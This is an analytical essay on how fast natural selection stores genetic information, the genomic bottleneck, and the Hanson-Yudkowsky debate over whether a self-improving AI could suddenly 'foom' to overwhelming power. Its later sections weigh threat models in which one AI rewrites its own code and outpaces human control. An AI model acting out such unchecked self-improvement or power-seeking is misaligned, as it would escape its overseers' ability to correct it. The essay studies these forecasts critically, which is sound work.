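Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and the improvement then takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden can think of no way for sex to speed this up. But the process takes this long only because each stage can begin only after the one before. In a sexual population, ten unrelated improvements of 4 bits each could spread at the same time, and all ten would need little more than 130 generations. Worden's example is realistic for complex organs whose parts depend on one another, while MacKay's model is closer to traits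 such as height, which many genes influence slightly.

MacKay had traced his disagreement with Worden to another assumption. In Worden's model, an individual's genes fix its chance of having children, whereas in MacKay's model, individuals compete with one another. This difference greatly affects how many mutations a population can survive, although Worden calls it a red herring. *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* uses an estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per person per generation. If each mutation independently causes a fixed number of deaths, 1 − e^(−2.2), or 89%, of potential offspring must fail to reproduce, and each couple would need 18 children to replace itself. In simulations by Lesecque and colleagues where people compete with one another, the population survives even with 10 to 100 harmful mutations per generation.

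### Later limits on storage and speed

*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) uses a thought experiment to define how much information selection has put into a genome. A prisoner, Alice, can send a message to her friend Bob only by catching wild flies and breeding them for many generations. She then releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The longest message that Alice can reliably send is the amount of information that selection can store. Bob may catch only one fly because the instructions for building an animal have to be present in every member of the species.

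If u is the error rate per base, a short genome that selection keeps free of errors can hold about 0.7/u bits. For u = 10^-8 this is 70 million bits, about a third of Yudkowsky's 200 million. The difference is partly because each position in Watkins's model holds one bit, while a DNA base holds two. Without sex, even a very long genome holds only on the order of (log N)/u bits in a population of N. With sex and a long enough genome, the capacity rises to about 0.1/u², or 10^15 bits. Each base is then only slightly more likely than chance to have the favoured letter, and the message is spread across a huge number of bases. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, so sexual species may have a version of the loophole that Aaronson thought evolution had missed. But the full capacity requires a genome much longer than 10^14 bases and a population of more than about 25 million. The result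 therefore rules out 1/u as a general limit, but it is not an estimate for mammals.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures information as the difference, in bits, between the populations that evolve under selection and those that would evolve without it. If selection fixes n letters of a genome and leaves the others to chance, the genome contains 2n bits. Selection can also store information in many weakly favoured variants. In one simulation, 1,000 genes contributed less than 0.1 bits each but 88 bits together.

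They also proved a new speed limit:

gain per generation ≤ k N C bits

Here N is the population size, k is 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents, and C measures, in bits, how unequal individuals' expected numbers of offspring are. Kimura's and Worden's limits were C alone, so the new limit is about N times higher. With N = 10,000 and a low C of 0.03, it allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate a population could gain 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since selection was sometimes strong and may have reversed earlier gains.

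Strong selection stores less information per unit of selection cost, C. Much of that cost comes from making a variant spread quickly, but only the variant's final success or failure counts as stored information. In the extreme case, only carriers of the variant reproduce, so it takes over in one generation and the population gains 1 bit per unit of C. Kimura and Worden arrived at such low limits because they left chance out of their models.

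How much information a population can maintain at a given cost is an open problem. Under weak selection, the formula of Hledík and colleagues gives about N/u bits per unit of C when N is much smaller than 1/u. For N = 10,000 and u = 10^-8, this is 10^12 bits, far more than the 3 billion bases of the human genome can hold. Genome length or some other factor must therefore set the limit in practice.

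In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020), Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens calculated how fit the fittest individual would have to be. They found that the logarithm of fitness has a variance of n u s, where n is the number of functional bases, u the rate of harmful mutations per base and s the harm each one does. If all 3 billion bases were functional, with u = 10^-8 and s = 0.001, the variance would be 0.03, and the fittest of a million people would have about 2.3 times the average number of surviving children, which is plausible. With s = 0.01, the figure would be about 12 times the average, which is much less plausible. Mutations therefore do not rule out a largely functional genome if most of them do little harm.

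### How much of the human genome selection preserves

Theory does not settle how much of the genome matters, so biologists estimate the amount by comparing species. Selection removes most changes to important bases, so these bases, which biologists call constrained, stay similar over tens of millions of years. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes this pattern as a strong survivorship bias.

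The Zoonomia project compared the genomes of 240 mammals and, in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), counted 100,651,377 constrained human bases, or 3.53% of the genome. The count is almost exactly Yudkowsky's 10^8 only by coincidence, since it depends on a statistical threshold chosen to keep false positives to about 5%. The project estimates that about 13% of the genome is under some constraint. With a looser threshold, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports 7.1% across mammals and 3.1% across primates. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compares pairs of mammals to catch sequence that became useful only recently, which a comparison of all mammals can miss.

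| Estimate | Share of the genome | Bases | Size at 2 bits per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's withdrawn limit | 3% | 100 million | 25 MB |
| Zoonomia, strict threshold | 3.5% | 101 million | 25 MB |
| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% | about 250 million | about 60 MB |
| Zoonomia, any constraint | about 13% | about 390 million | about 100 MB |
| Whole genome | 100% | 3 billion | 750 MB |

The sizes in the table are only rough guides to information content. Hledík and colleagues point out that a constrained stretch probably holds less than 2 bits per base, because other sequences would often work equally well. Stretches without detectable constraint could still hold a lot of information in many variants with tiny effects. The true figure may therefore be several times Yudkowsky's, but it cannot be more than 30 times his, because the whole genome holds only 750 megabytes.

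### The genomic bottleneck

In the comments under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky wrote that it must be possible in principle to specify the brain's core learning algorithms in 25 megabytes. His calculation failed, but the point still holds if 25 megabytes is replaced with 750. According to *Constructive connectomics* (2022), a simple list of the connections in a mouse brain would take about 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times the capacity of a mammal's genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and experience must supply much of the detail. The DNA is not quite the whole description, because a fertilized egg also inherits the cell machinery that reads the genome.

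The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this constraint the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. It is a puzzle because many animals can do a great deal with almost no learning. Spiders build webs, for example, and whales swim soon after birth. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, studied the puzzle with artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a small network to act as the genome for a much larger one. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them. It had too few parameters to store every connection separately, so it had to find regularities in the wiring.

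The team used this method to compress several standard networks by a factor of hundreds or more. Networks rebuilt from the compressed descriptions performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. When the original task was harder, compression also helped the networks learn new, related tasks, apparently because it kept the general features of the wiring and discarded the accidental ones. The experiments show that a small genome can encode substantial innate ability. But gradient descent produced both the original networks and their compressed descriptions, so the experiments do not show how well natural selection would have done.

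Worden uses his speed limit to derive a much smaller figure for the brain. He assumes 100 million generations of animals with brains and a tenth of a bit per generation for brain design, which gives 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte. He also infers that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. Both conclusions depend on the speed limit, which Hledík and colleagues found to be far too strict in general. However, the human brain's recent growth did take up only a small part of the time in which animals have had brains.

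An algorithm with a short description can be good or bad. The update rule of gradient descent fits on one line and trains most current AI models, but most short programs do nothing useful. A blind search has fewer possibilities to cover when the description is short, so evolution may have come closer to the best possible learning rule than to the best possible wiring. However, Hledík finds that selection on gene regulation tends to reduce the information needed for a given level of fitness, because information is hard to maintain. Selection could therefore have favored a simpler learning rule over a better one that took more DNA to specify.

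Nor does compactness make a better algorithm easy for engineers to find, since there are 2^8,000,000 different programs of one megabyte.

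## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate what evolution's record implies

In June 2008 Yudkowsky went beyond evolution's slowness, arguing that the history of life shows how progress goes when the process that makes improvements hardly improves itself, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would break with that history. Hanson replied on the same blog the same day, and the two returned to the subject in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name lists 55 posts up to the end of the exchange, three of them by the guests Carl Shulman and James Miller.

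Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, a jump they called "foom". Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. Nobody had seen a machine do this, so both argued from earlier jumps in the history of life and human societies.

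### The protected meta level

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky's post of 23 June, separates the things that a process improves (the object level) from the process itself (the meta level). Before humans existed, natural selection was the meta level, and animals such as cats and dinosaurs were the object level. One adaptation often makes others possible, so the products can improve at an accelerating rate. But a better cat does not make selection work better. Yudkowsky compares selection to someone who jumps between islands and finds that good islands tend to lie near better ones, but whose legs never change. He calls a meta level "protected" when improvements at the object level do not change it.

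Animal brains changed this little. A beaver cannot work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans can design a huge range of things and pass on their skills, but Yudkowsky holds that the human brain has also become a protected level. Scientists' brains have the same parts as the first farmers' brains did. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

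Yudkowsky allows for a few exceptions. Cells, DNA and sex changed how selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. He thinks such changes started the great epochs of history, although he considers the biological ones simple enough for a good programmer to think of within ten minutes. He argues that an AI that understood and rewrote all its own code would go much further. The laws of physics would still constrain it, but no fixed part would be doing the optimizing.

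The formulas of 2007 were about how slowly selection improves organisms. In 2008 Yudkowsky added that selection itself began by accident and was never designed, so the meta level should have plenty of room for improvement. He expected a weak AI to fail to exploit that room, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also thought that an invention that only touched the protected level, such as a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, might cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years without changing the basic pattern of growth. He conceded in the post that all this was "mere analogic reasoning", good for qualitative predictions at best.

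### Hanson's test against fossils and growth rates

Hanson's reply, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, tries to derive testable predictions from Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson reads the theory as ranking innovations by how much they speed up the growth of capability. New optimizing processes, such as natural selection or brains with culture, should have the largest effect, followed by changes to an existing process, such as sex or science, and then by object-level inventions.

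The fossil record gives this ranking little support. Hanson lists five dramatic events: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual eukaryotes and multicellular animals. At most two of them changed how selection works, and none introduced a new optimizing process. Human culture's arrival is far less noticeable in the fossil record than any of the five. Hanson grants that the record is poor and that only a loose match could be expected. The record also can't show the start of natural selection, which tops the ranking, because the oldest fossils are of cells that selection had already produced.

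Hanson has better data for later periods. He measures capability by population and use of resources, and finds three sharp rises in the growth rate: the appearance of humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The rises are similar in size, but the theory implies that the first should be far larger than the others. Their causes do not fit the theory either. Few early farmers could write, and writing did little to improve their crops. Hanson thinks farming began once people had gathered enough knowledge of plants and animals to live off the land near one place. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support. He concludes that being able to change one's own meta level does not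 bring the wisdom to change it usefully.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was reading too much into the post, and said that farming had not even occurred to him as a major innovation. He described it as an object-level trick that let the same land support perhaps a hundred times as many people, produced surpluses, and led to writing through cities and specialized trades. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to speed things up if past ones had no clear relation to past speed-ups.

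Yudkowsky answered at greater length in November, in *Observing Optimization*. He argued that population is a poor measure of how well evolution is working. Suppose a fixed supply of prey limits the number of wolves. Wolves that burn 10% more energy to hunt 20% better can replace the others, and the population then shrinks because each wolf needs more food. Complexity is hard to measure too. Williams had pointed out that the "simple" liver fluke, which takes a series of different body forms in snails and sheep, has a more complex life cycle than a frog. Yudkowsky would look instead at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones after conditions change, and at how much genetic information a species can maintain. He expected sexual reproduction to have increased both.

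Theory supports Yudkowsky on the amount of information. MacKay's result, which had refuted Yudkowsky's calculation a year earlier, implies that sex greatly increased the size of the genome that selection can maintain. Fossils would not show this increase, but the increase is among the best evidence that a meta-level change can matter a great deal.

In a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a reader made another defence, arguing that deeper changes take longer to become visible. An object-level invention raises capability at once, a better method of inventing raises the rate at which capability grows, and a better way of finding methods raises the rate at which that rate grows. Writing could therefore have been decisive without producing a kink in the growth curve when it appeared. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a long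 enough delay can reconcile almost any date with almost any cause.

Hanson said he could not see how Yudkowsky could be confident in abstractions that did not connect to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how much weight he put on those abstractions. He thought that predicting the doubling time of the next growth curve would require a close fit to the data, but that judging whether growth would be smooth or abrupt would require much less.

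### Slope, resources and efficiency

*Life's Story Continues*, also from November, replaces the simple ranking with three factors that set the speed of a search. *Slope* is the number and quality of the improvements close to the current design. *Resources* are whatever the search uses up, such as the individuals in a population or the computing power available to a program. *Efficiency* is how much search a given amount of resources produces, which depends on how the optimizer works. Only a change in efficiency is clearly a change to the meta level.

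Yudkowsky guessed that extra resources bring diminishing returns in evolution, with speed rising as the logarithm of population size. He did not work this out, but a simple case shows the idea. Suppose that the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution with mean b, so that small benefits are common and large ones rare. The best of n such mutations then has an expected benefit of about

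b × (ln n + 0.58)

The best of a thousand mutations gives a benefit of about 7.5b and the best of a million gives about 14.4b, so a thousand times as many candidates yield slightly less than twice the benefit. Slope is not limited in this way, because if every new gene creates further opportunities for improvement, progress can accelerate exponentially even though the optimizer does not change.

With these factors Yudkowsky went through Hanson's fossil events one by one.

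| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's account |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Steeper slope, because a cell keeps the products of its own chemistry; calling it a meta-level change is a matter of taste |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The clearest meta-level change |
| Multicellular animals | 0.6 | Steeper slope, because cells with the same genes can specialize |

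His dismissal of the eukaryotes looks less convincing now. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025) argues that their origin changed how evolution searches. Finding ever longer proteins had become too hard, so proteins stopped lengthening while genes continued to grow, mostly by adding DNA that regulates other DNA. If that is right, the origin of eukaryotes belongs with sex among the changes to how evolution searches.

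Yudkowsky's new account is more plausible than the ranking Hanson attacked, but it predicts less. He now said that a purely object-level innovation could have a huge impact, and that most of what the historical record shows comes from slope, because meta-level changes are rare. Hanson agreed that meta-level innovations may be larger on average, and added that many other features predict how much an innovation matters. By then the record no longer counted for or against Yudkowsky. His thesis was now the conditional claim that if life progressed this far with almost no feedback to the meta level, feedback should make an enormous difference.

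### Whether evolution improves itself

Yudkowsky argued that meta-level changes are rare because evolution cannot favour a trait for speeding up adaptation a thousand generations later. The trait must also help its carriers within roughly the next two generations, or it will disappear. He thought a creative biologist could come up with five good improvements to evolution in five minutes, but that none would have an immediate advantage or be simple enough to arise. He noted that even the wheel is known to have evolved only three times.

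Biologists study this question under the name evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce useful inherited variation. Some of their results support him, such as the 2008 finding that mutation rates do not evolve to serve long-term adaptation. But a single mutation rate applies to the whole genome, and selection may be better at shaping which variations arise.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution does learn. Genes switch one another on and off as an embryo develops, so the links between them determine which traits change together when a gene mutates. Selection acts on those links too. If long forelegs have repeatedly been useful together with long hind legs, selection can strengthen the links that make both pairs lengthen at once. This is mathematically similar to a simple learning rule for neural networks that strengthens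 connections between units that are active together. A trained network can handle new examples if they share some structure with its training data. Watson and Szathmáry suggest that a lineage can similarly produce variations that suit new conditions, without foresight, when those conditions resemble past ones. Their article is an opinion piece that relies on theory and simulations, so it shows how evolution could learn, but not how often or how well real species do it.

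In 2025 Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey reported a direct demonstration in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*. They grew lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had to mutate back and forth between making cellulose and not making it. Whenever a lineage failed to switch in time, the team replaced it with a copy of a successful one. Eventually a stretch of DNA evolved that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before. It contained a short repeated sequence, and gaining or losing a repeat turned cellulose production on or off. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar switches, which help them evade immune systems.

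The experiment contradicts Yudkowsky's two-generation rule in its strict form. A high mutation rate at that spot gave a single bacterium no immediate benefit, but it spread because lineages with it survived the next change of conditions. However, the researchers made the survival of whole lineages depend on their ability to adapt, and repeated the same two demands many times. In nature, competition between lineages is usually weaker and conditions are less regular.

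Selection therefore improves its own search more often than Yudkowsky allowed, and the level he called "protected" is better described as slow to change. But the known improvements only make changes that worked before more likely to occur again, and none lets evolution plan a mechanism with many new parts. His contrast between evolution and an AI that understands its own code still holds, but it is a difference of degree.

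### The sceptic who has seen only evolution

*Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans and have never seen intelligence. Skeptic knows that evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years to produce a complex adaptation. He can imagine that brains might work 50% faster, but they would then need another eight billion years to catch up. Believer suggests that they might work a thousand times faster. Skeptic asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, and how they could know whether a change works without millions of tests. He also doesn't see why humans should leave chimpanzees behind, because he thinks that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genes with humans, should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

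Believer has only vague answers. He says a brain can learn from one test about designs it has not tested, but he can't explain how. Yudkowsky also makes him much too timid. Believer's boldest forecast is that a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years.

In the dialogue, Skeptic mistakenly assumes that every search must be as slow as the only one he has seen. Another kind of search may need far fewer trials. This is the inefficiency claim, and the history of technology confirms it. But Yudkowsky chose an episode that he knew had ended in a break. An observer who expected a comparable break from every new kind of organism would have been wrong almost every time.

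One reader asked how the dialogue differed from the "surface analogies" that Yudkowsky objected to in Hanson's work. Yudkowsky replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said he meant the dialogue to counter the feeling that a forecast must be wrong because it sounds absurd.

### Will growth fizzle or explode?

In two posts at the start of December, Yudkowsky argued that feedback should change the shape of growth. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a chain of causes behind any human achievement. Natural selection built the brain, brains invented methods such as science, the methods produced knowledge, and people used the knowledge to build bridges. An AI that redesigns its own thinking applies its knowledge to the thinking that produced it, so the chain becomes a loop.

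*Hard Takeoff* illustrates this with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings y grow in proportion to time t:

y = mt

If the owner reinvests the interest in more bonds, growth depends on the amount already there:

dy/dt = my

The solution of this equation is exponential. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to behave even less smoothly, because its feedback would run through a chain of such equations. Either each improvement would yield too little to make the next one possible and progress would stop, or growth would explode. He gave two examples of progress stopping. A compiler, which translates programs into efficient machine code, can optimize its own code, but it gets only a single boost in speed, perhaps 50%. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to them and then stopped making progress. He thought a steady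 rise at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he called this narrow possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

A commenter objected that the equation contains no such keyhole, because the constant m can take any value and growth can be slow or fast accordingly. The doubling time is ln 2/m, which gives about 14 years for m = 0.05 per year, one year for m = 0.7 and one day for m = 250. Reinvesting the interest on the bond closes the loop without making growth explosive. After 30 years, a $200 bond at 5% returns $500 in all if the owner spends the interest, and about $860 if the owner reinvests it.

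The objection is correct about that equation. The more general equation from the 1998 exchange, dy/dt = k y^a, does have a sharp boundary at a = 1, but near the boundary the difference can take many years to matter. If ability y starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, then after five years ability has grown 9-fold for a = 0.9, 12-fold for a = 1 and 18-fold for a = 1.1. After 20 years, it has grown about 1,000-fold and 22,000-fold in the first two cases and become infinite in the third. How soon people would notice the difference depends on k, which Yudkowsky had no estimate of.

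Another reader argued that someone who cannot predict the curve quantitatively cannot rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without being able to predict its path. He reasoned that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably turn out either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. This treats the speed of an AI's progress as a random draw from a huge range. But people would design the early versions, pay for the computers and do most of the work, as the same reader pointed out, so progress would at least begin at a human pace.

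Yudkowsky had a better argument for an explosion, which did not depend on chance. If constant effort produces steady progress, then effort that grows in proportion to ability produces exponential growth. If constant effort produces accelerating progress, that growth is faster than exponential. He believed that in evolution, a roughly constant process of selection had improved brains at a steady or rising pace up to the human level. The argument depends on selection having been roughly constant, which the work on evolvability puts in some doubt. If evolution's search became more efficient over time, progress could have stayed steady even as further improvements became harder. The argument also requires evidence that progress was steady, which Yudkowsky tried to provide in more detail in 2013.

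Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If each doubling takes 18 months of research, and the researchers are programs that run on the newest chips, then the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the next 9, then 4.5, and the whole infinite series ends after three years. He expected the acceleration to last for as long as the exponential law would otherwise have held, but not to reach infinity.

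Hanson found such mathematics unpersuasive. In *Wrapping Up* he wrote that dozens of factors usually grow together and speed each other up, yet the total nearly always grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a higher rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and omits diminishing returns can easily produce an explosion. In the chip example, suppose 9 of the 18 months are spent building factories and running physical tests, which faster thinking does not shorten. Successive doublings then take 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months and level off at 9, so growth settles at twice its original rate instead of exploding.

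### Faster hardware and better software

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump, some of which did not depend on feedback. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Processors in 2008 ran at 2 billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at best about 100 times a second. He suspected that the brain uses billions of neurons in parallel mainly to make up for their slowness, and that a medium-sized computer cluster could think at a high level much faster than a person. A commenter replied that his estimate ignored the computing power this parallelism provides.

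In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's physical parts fall short of known limits by a factor of around a million in speed and energy use, and that there is no reason to think its software is any closer to what is possible. As evidence, he cited the many known errors in human reasoning and the stupidity of natural selection, which "designed the retina backward".

The inference from hardware to software is weak. Neurons are slow because of how cells conduct signals, and no mutation could give an animal metal wiring. No comparable limit is known for the rule by which neurons learn. The reasoning errors are evidence about deliberate thought, a layer of the mind that evolved recently and where Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter had expected to find the faults. A machine that ran the brain's algorithm a million times faster would be extremely powerful even if the algorithm could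 not be improved, so the speed argument can succeed without the claim that the algorithm has room for improvement, and it does not support that claim.

### Leaks and small improvements

Hanson's main argument was about who gains from an innovation. He began the November exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep using its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He wrote that even a tiny chance of success might tempt investors, but asked what could convince them that the plan had one. He later asked why a small team's AI should be more plausible. The closest real case was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its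 own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that travelling to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that many builders and users accumulate.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson similarly argued that life left non-living matter behind, and humans left other animals behind, because useful innovations could hardly cross those boundaries. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes that made human brains better, so the improvement spread only as humans spread. Farmers and factory owners could copy one another, so the first to farm or industrialize gained much smaller leads. This account is more precise than the ranking by level because it explains why transitions of similar size differed so much in how widely their gains were shared. It also implies that a rapid rise in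 AI capability could benefit many developers together.

Yudkowsky accepted the point about species but drew the opposite conclusion for AI. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he observed that AI programs of the time shared almost nothing they had learned. Programmers could buy data, but they could not transfer a skill between systems with different designs. He argued that an AI could easily rewrite its own code but would struggle to sell the change to an AI built differently, so most of the gains would stay with the system that made them. Humans would be even worse off, because they could no more adopt an improved thinking algorithm than chimpanzees could adopt a human brain.

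Hanson thought the disagreement was mainly about how much depends on an AI's architecture, its basic design, and how much on its content, the many small pieces it has learned or been given. If content matters most and developers share standards, the whole industry may grow fast without any single project getting far ahead. For one AI to take off alone, it would need a series of deep insights into architecture, each powerful enough to lead to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would multiply that power by about a million, but Hanson thought even that would be far too little. He saw no sign of such a series in AI research, and asked whether one had ever occurred in natural selection.

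Yudkowsky had already named a few candidates in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. When the ribosome evolved, it could make a far wider range of proteins than the cell needed, which made many later adaptations easier to evolve. Neurons probably contain general learning rules that evolution reused for many new purposes. Both discoveries were powerful, but they came billions of years apart, which suggests that deep improvements exist but blind search finds them very rarely. How quickly researchers or AIs could find them is a separate question, which the two men argued about again in 2017 over the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

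### How far to trust untested abstractions

A disagreement about method underlay these disputes. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson wrote that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that they should prove useful on familiar problems, where people can check them, before anyone applies them to a distant future. Economists had spent decades testing their concepts of growth and innovation against data, while Yudkowsky's concept of "optimization" was largely his own and few others had used it.

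Yudkowsky asked which concepts tested before humans existed would have predicted their arrival. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough information to predict it. This is a serious concession, because the arrival of humans is one of the transitions he extrapolated from. But it shows only that tested concepts can fail, and gives no reason to trust untested ones.

Yudkowsky further replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions* that the same data can fit several theories. Moore's law might describe progress per year, per dollar invested or per hour of researchers' thought. The data could not distinguish these while human engineers did all the work, but they give very different forecasts once fast machines do it. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers made minds cheaper and more numerous but never faster. He argued that a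 hundred researchers working for a hundred years can do things that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year, because each idea must build on earlier ones. Hanson answered that economists normally start with a single quantity for all labour, and that companies do trade off speed against cost when they hire. He accepted that research might need a different function.

Hanson was also unsure of his own extrapolation. He used it to predict that the next transition would bring a doubling time of a week to a month for the world economy, but he saw a 25% to 50% chance that history would depart from the pattern.

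## 2013: Human evolution as evidence about returns to better brain design

Hanson objected in 2008 that Yudkowsky's abstractions did not connect to the historical record. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to connect them using the fossils of human ancestors. He took evolution's inefficiency as given and looked at whether each improvement to the brain had made the next one harder to find. He saw no sign that it had, since a poor search under roughly steady pressure had kept improving the brains of hominids, his word for humans and their ancestors since the split from chimpanzees. He concluded that better designers should not meet steeply diminishing returns either.

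### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky takes his measure of feedback from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split atoms, which release further neutrons, and k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in this way. For AI, k stands for the further improvement that comes from reinvesting one unit of improvement. (It is unrelated to the constant k in the growth equations of 1998.)

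One unit brings k units in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the gains add up to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.5, the total gain levels off at twice the original gain. With k = 0.9, it levels off at ten times the original. If k stays above 1, the total grows without limit, and at k = 1.1 the fiftieth round alone adds roughly 117 times the original gain. Yudkowsky calls the case below 1 a "fizzle", slightly above 1 "combustion" and far above 1 an "explosion". The argument for a fizzle is that many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Combustion is roughly how he understands Hanson's position, in which many AIs together speed up the world economy and no single one gets far ahead of the others.

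Whether growth continues depends on k, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI with a k of 1.1 would double its gains in about seven rounds, which would take a week if each round were a day of rewriting code, or about 15 years if each round required a new chip factory that took two years to build. Yudkowsky expects short rounds, because an AI could improve its code or rent more computers without waiting for factories.

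Nobody can measure k for an AI that does not exist yet, and k would fall as the AI used up the easy improvements. The fossils matter because they might show how quickly k would fall.

### Three ways the fossil record could have looked

Suppose selection for intelligence was steady, and the step from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, to *Homo erectus* increased ability as much as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. By Yudkowsky's dates, the two steps together took 5 million years. How that time divides between them depends on the returns to selection.

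| Returns to selection | Selection needed for the later step | *Australopithecus* to *erectus* | *erectus* to *sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply diminishing | 10 times the earlier step | 0.45 million years | 4.55 million years |
| Constant | Same as the earlier step | 2.5 million years | 2.5 million years |
| Increasing | Half the earlier step | 3.3 million years | 1.7 million years |
| Yudkowsky's dates | – | 3.2 million years | 1.8 million years |

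The real dates look like increasing returns, but only because the example treats the two steps as equal. Yudkowsky himself notes that anyone can pick three named fossils with convenient gaps between them. If the earlier step was 1.8 times as large as the later one, returns were constant. If returns fell tenfold, it was about 18 times as large. He doubts this because tools, campfires, the shape of the throat and a graph of brain sizes suggest to him a steady or slightly accelerating rise. Such evidence can count against a tenfold fall, but it is too rough to rule out a smaller one. Returns would have halved if the earlier step was 3.6 times as large, and there is no scale of intelligence for checking whether it was.

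His other evidence is that one species now dominates the planet. If each advance were much harder than the last, he argues, the leader should have slowed down and others should have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, but none has taken over by being far more poisonous than its rivals. But Neanderthals were near-equals with brains as large as ours, and they disappeared only about 40,000 years ago, so the gap between humans and the next species is partly the result of extinctions.

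The fossil record also stops at *Homo sapiens*, so it cannot show how much further brain design could improve. Some improvement is probably still possible. Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should suddenly become harder just above the human level, and a barrier at exactly that point would be a strange coincidence.

### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which selection could have put to other uses, such as the immune system. If an extra unit of energy led to more offspring when spent on one organ than on another, selection would shift energy to the first. In a rough equilibrium, the last unit spent on each organ should therefore add about the same number of offspring.

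Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking were worth little, selection would favor a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by his figure. He infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. When he announced the paper in *New report*, he presented this idea as new to readers. He added that the growth is not direct evidence of how intelligence rises with brain size.

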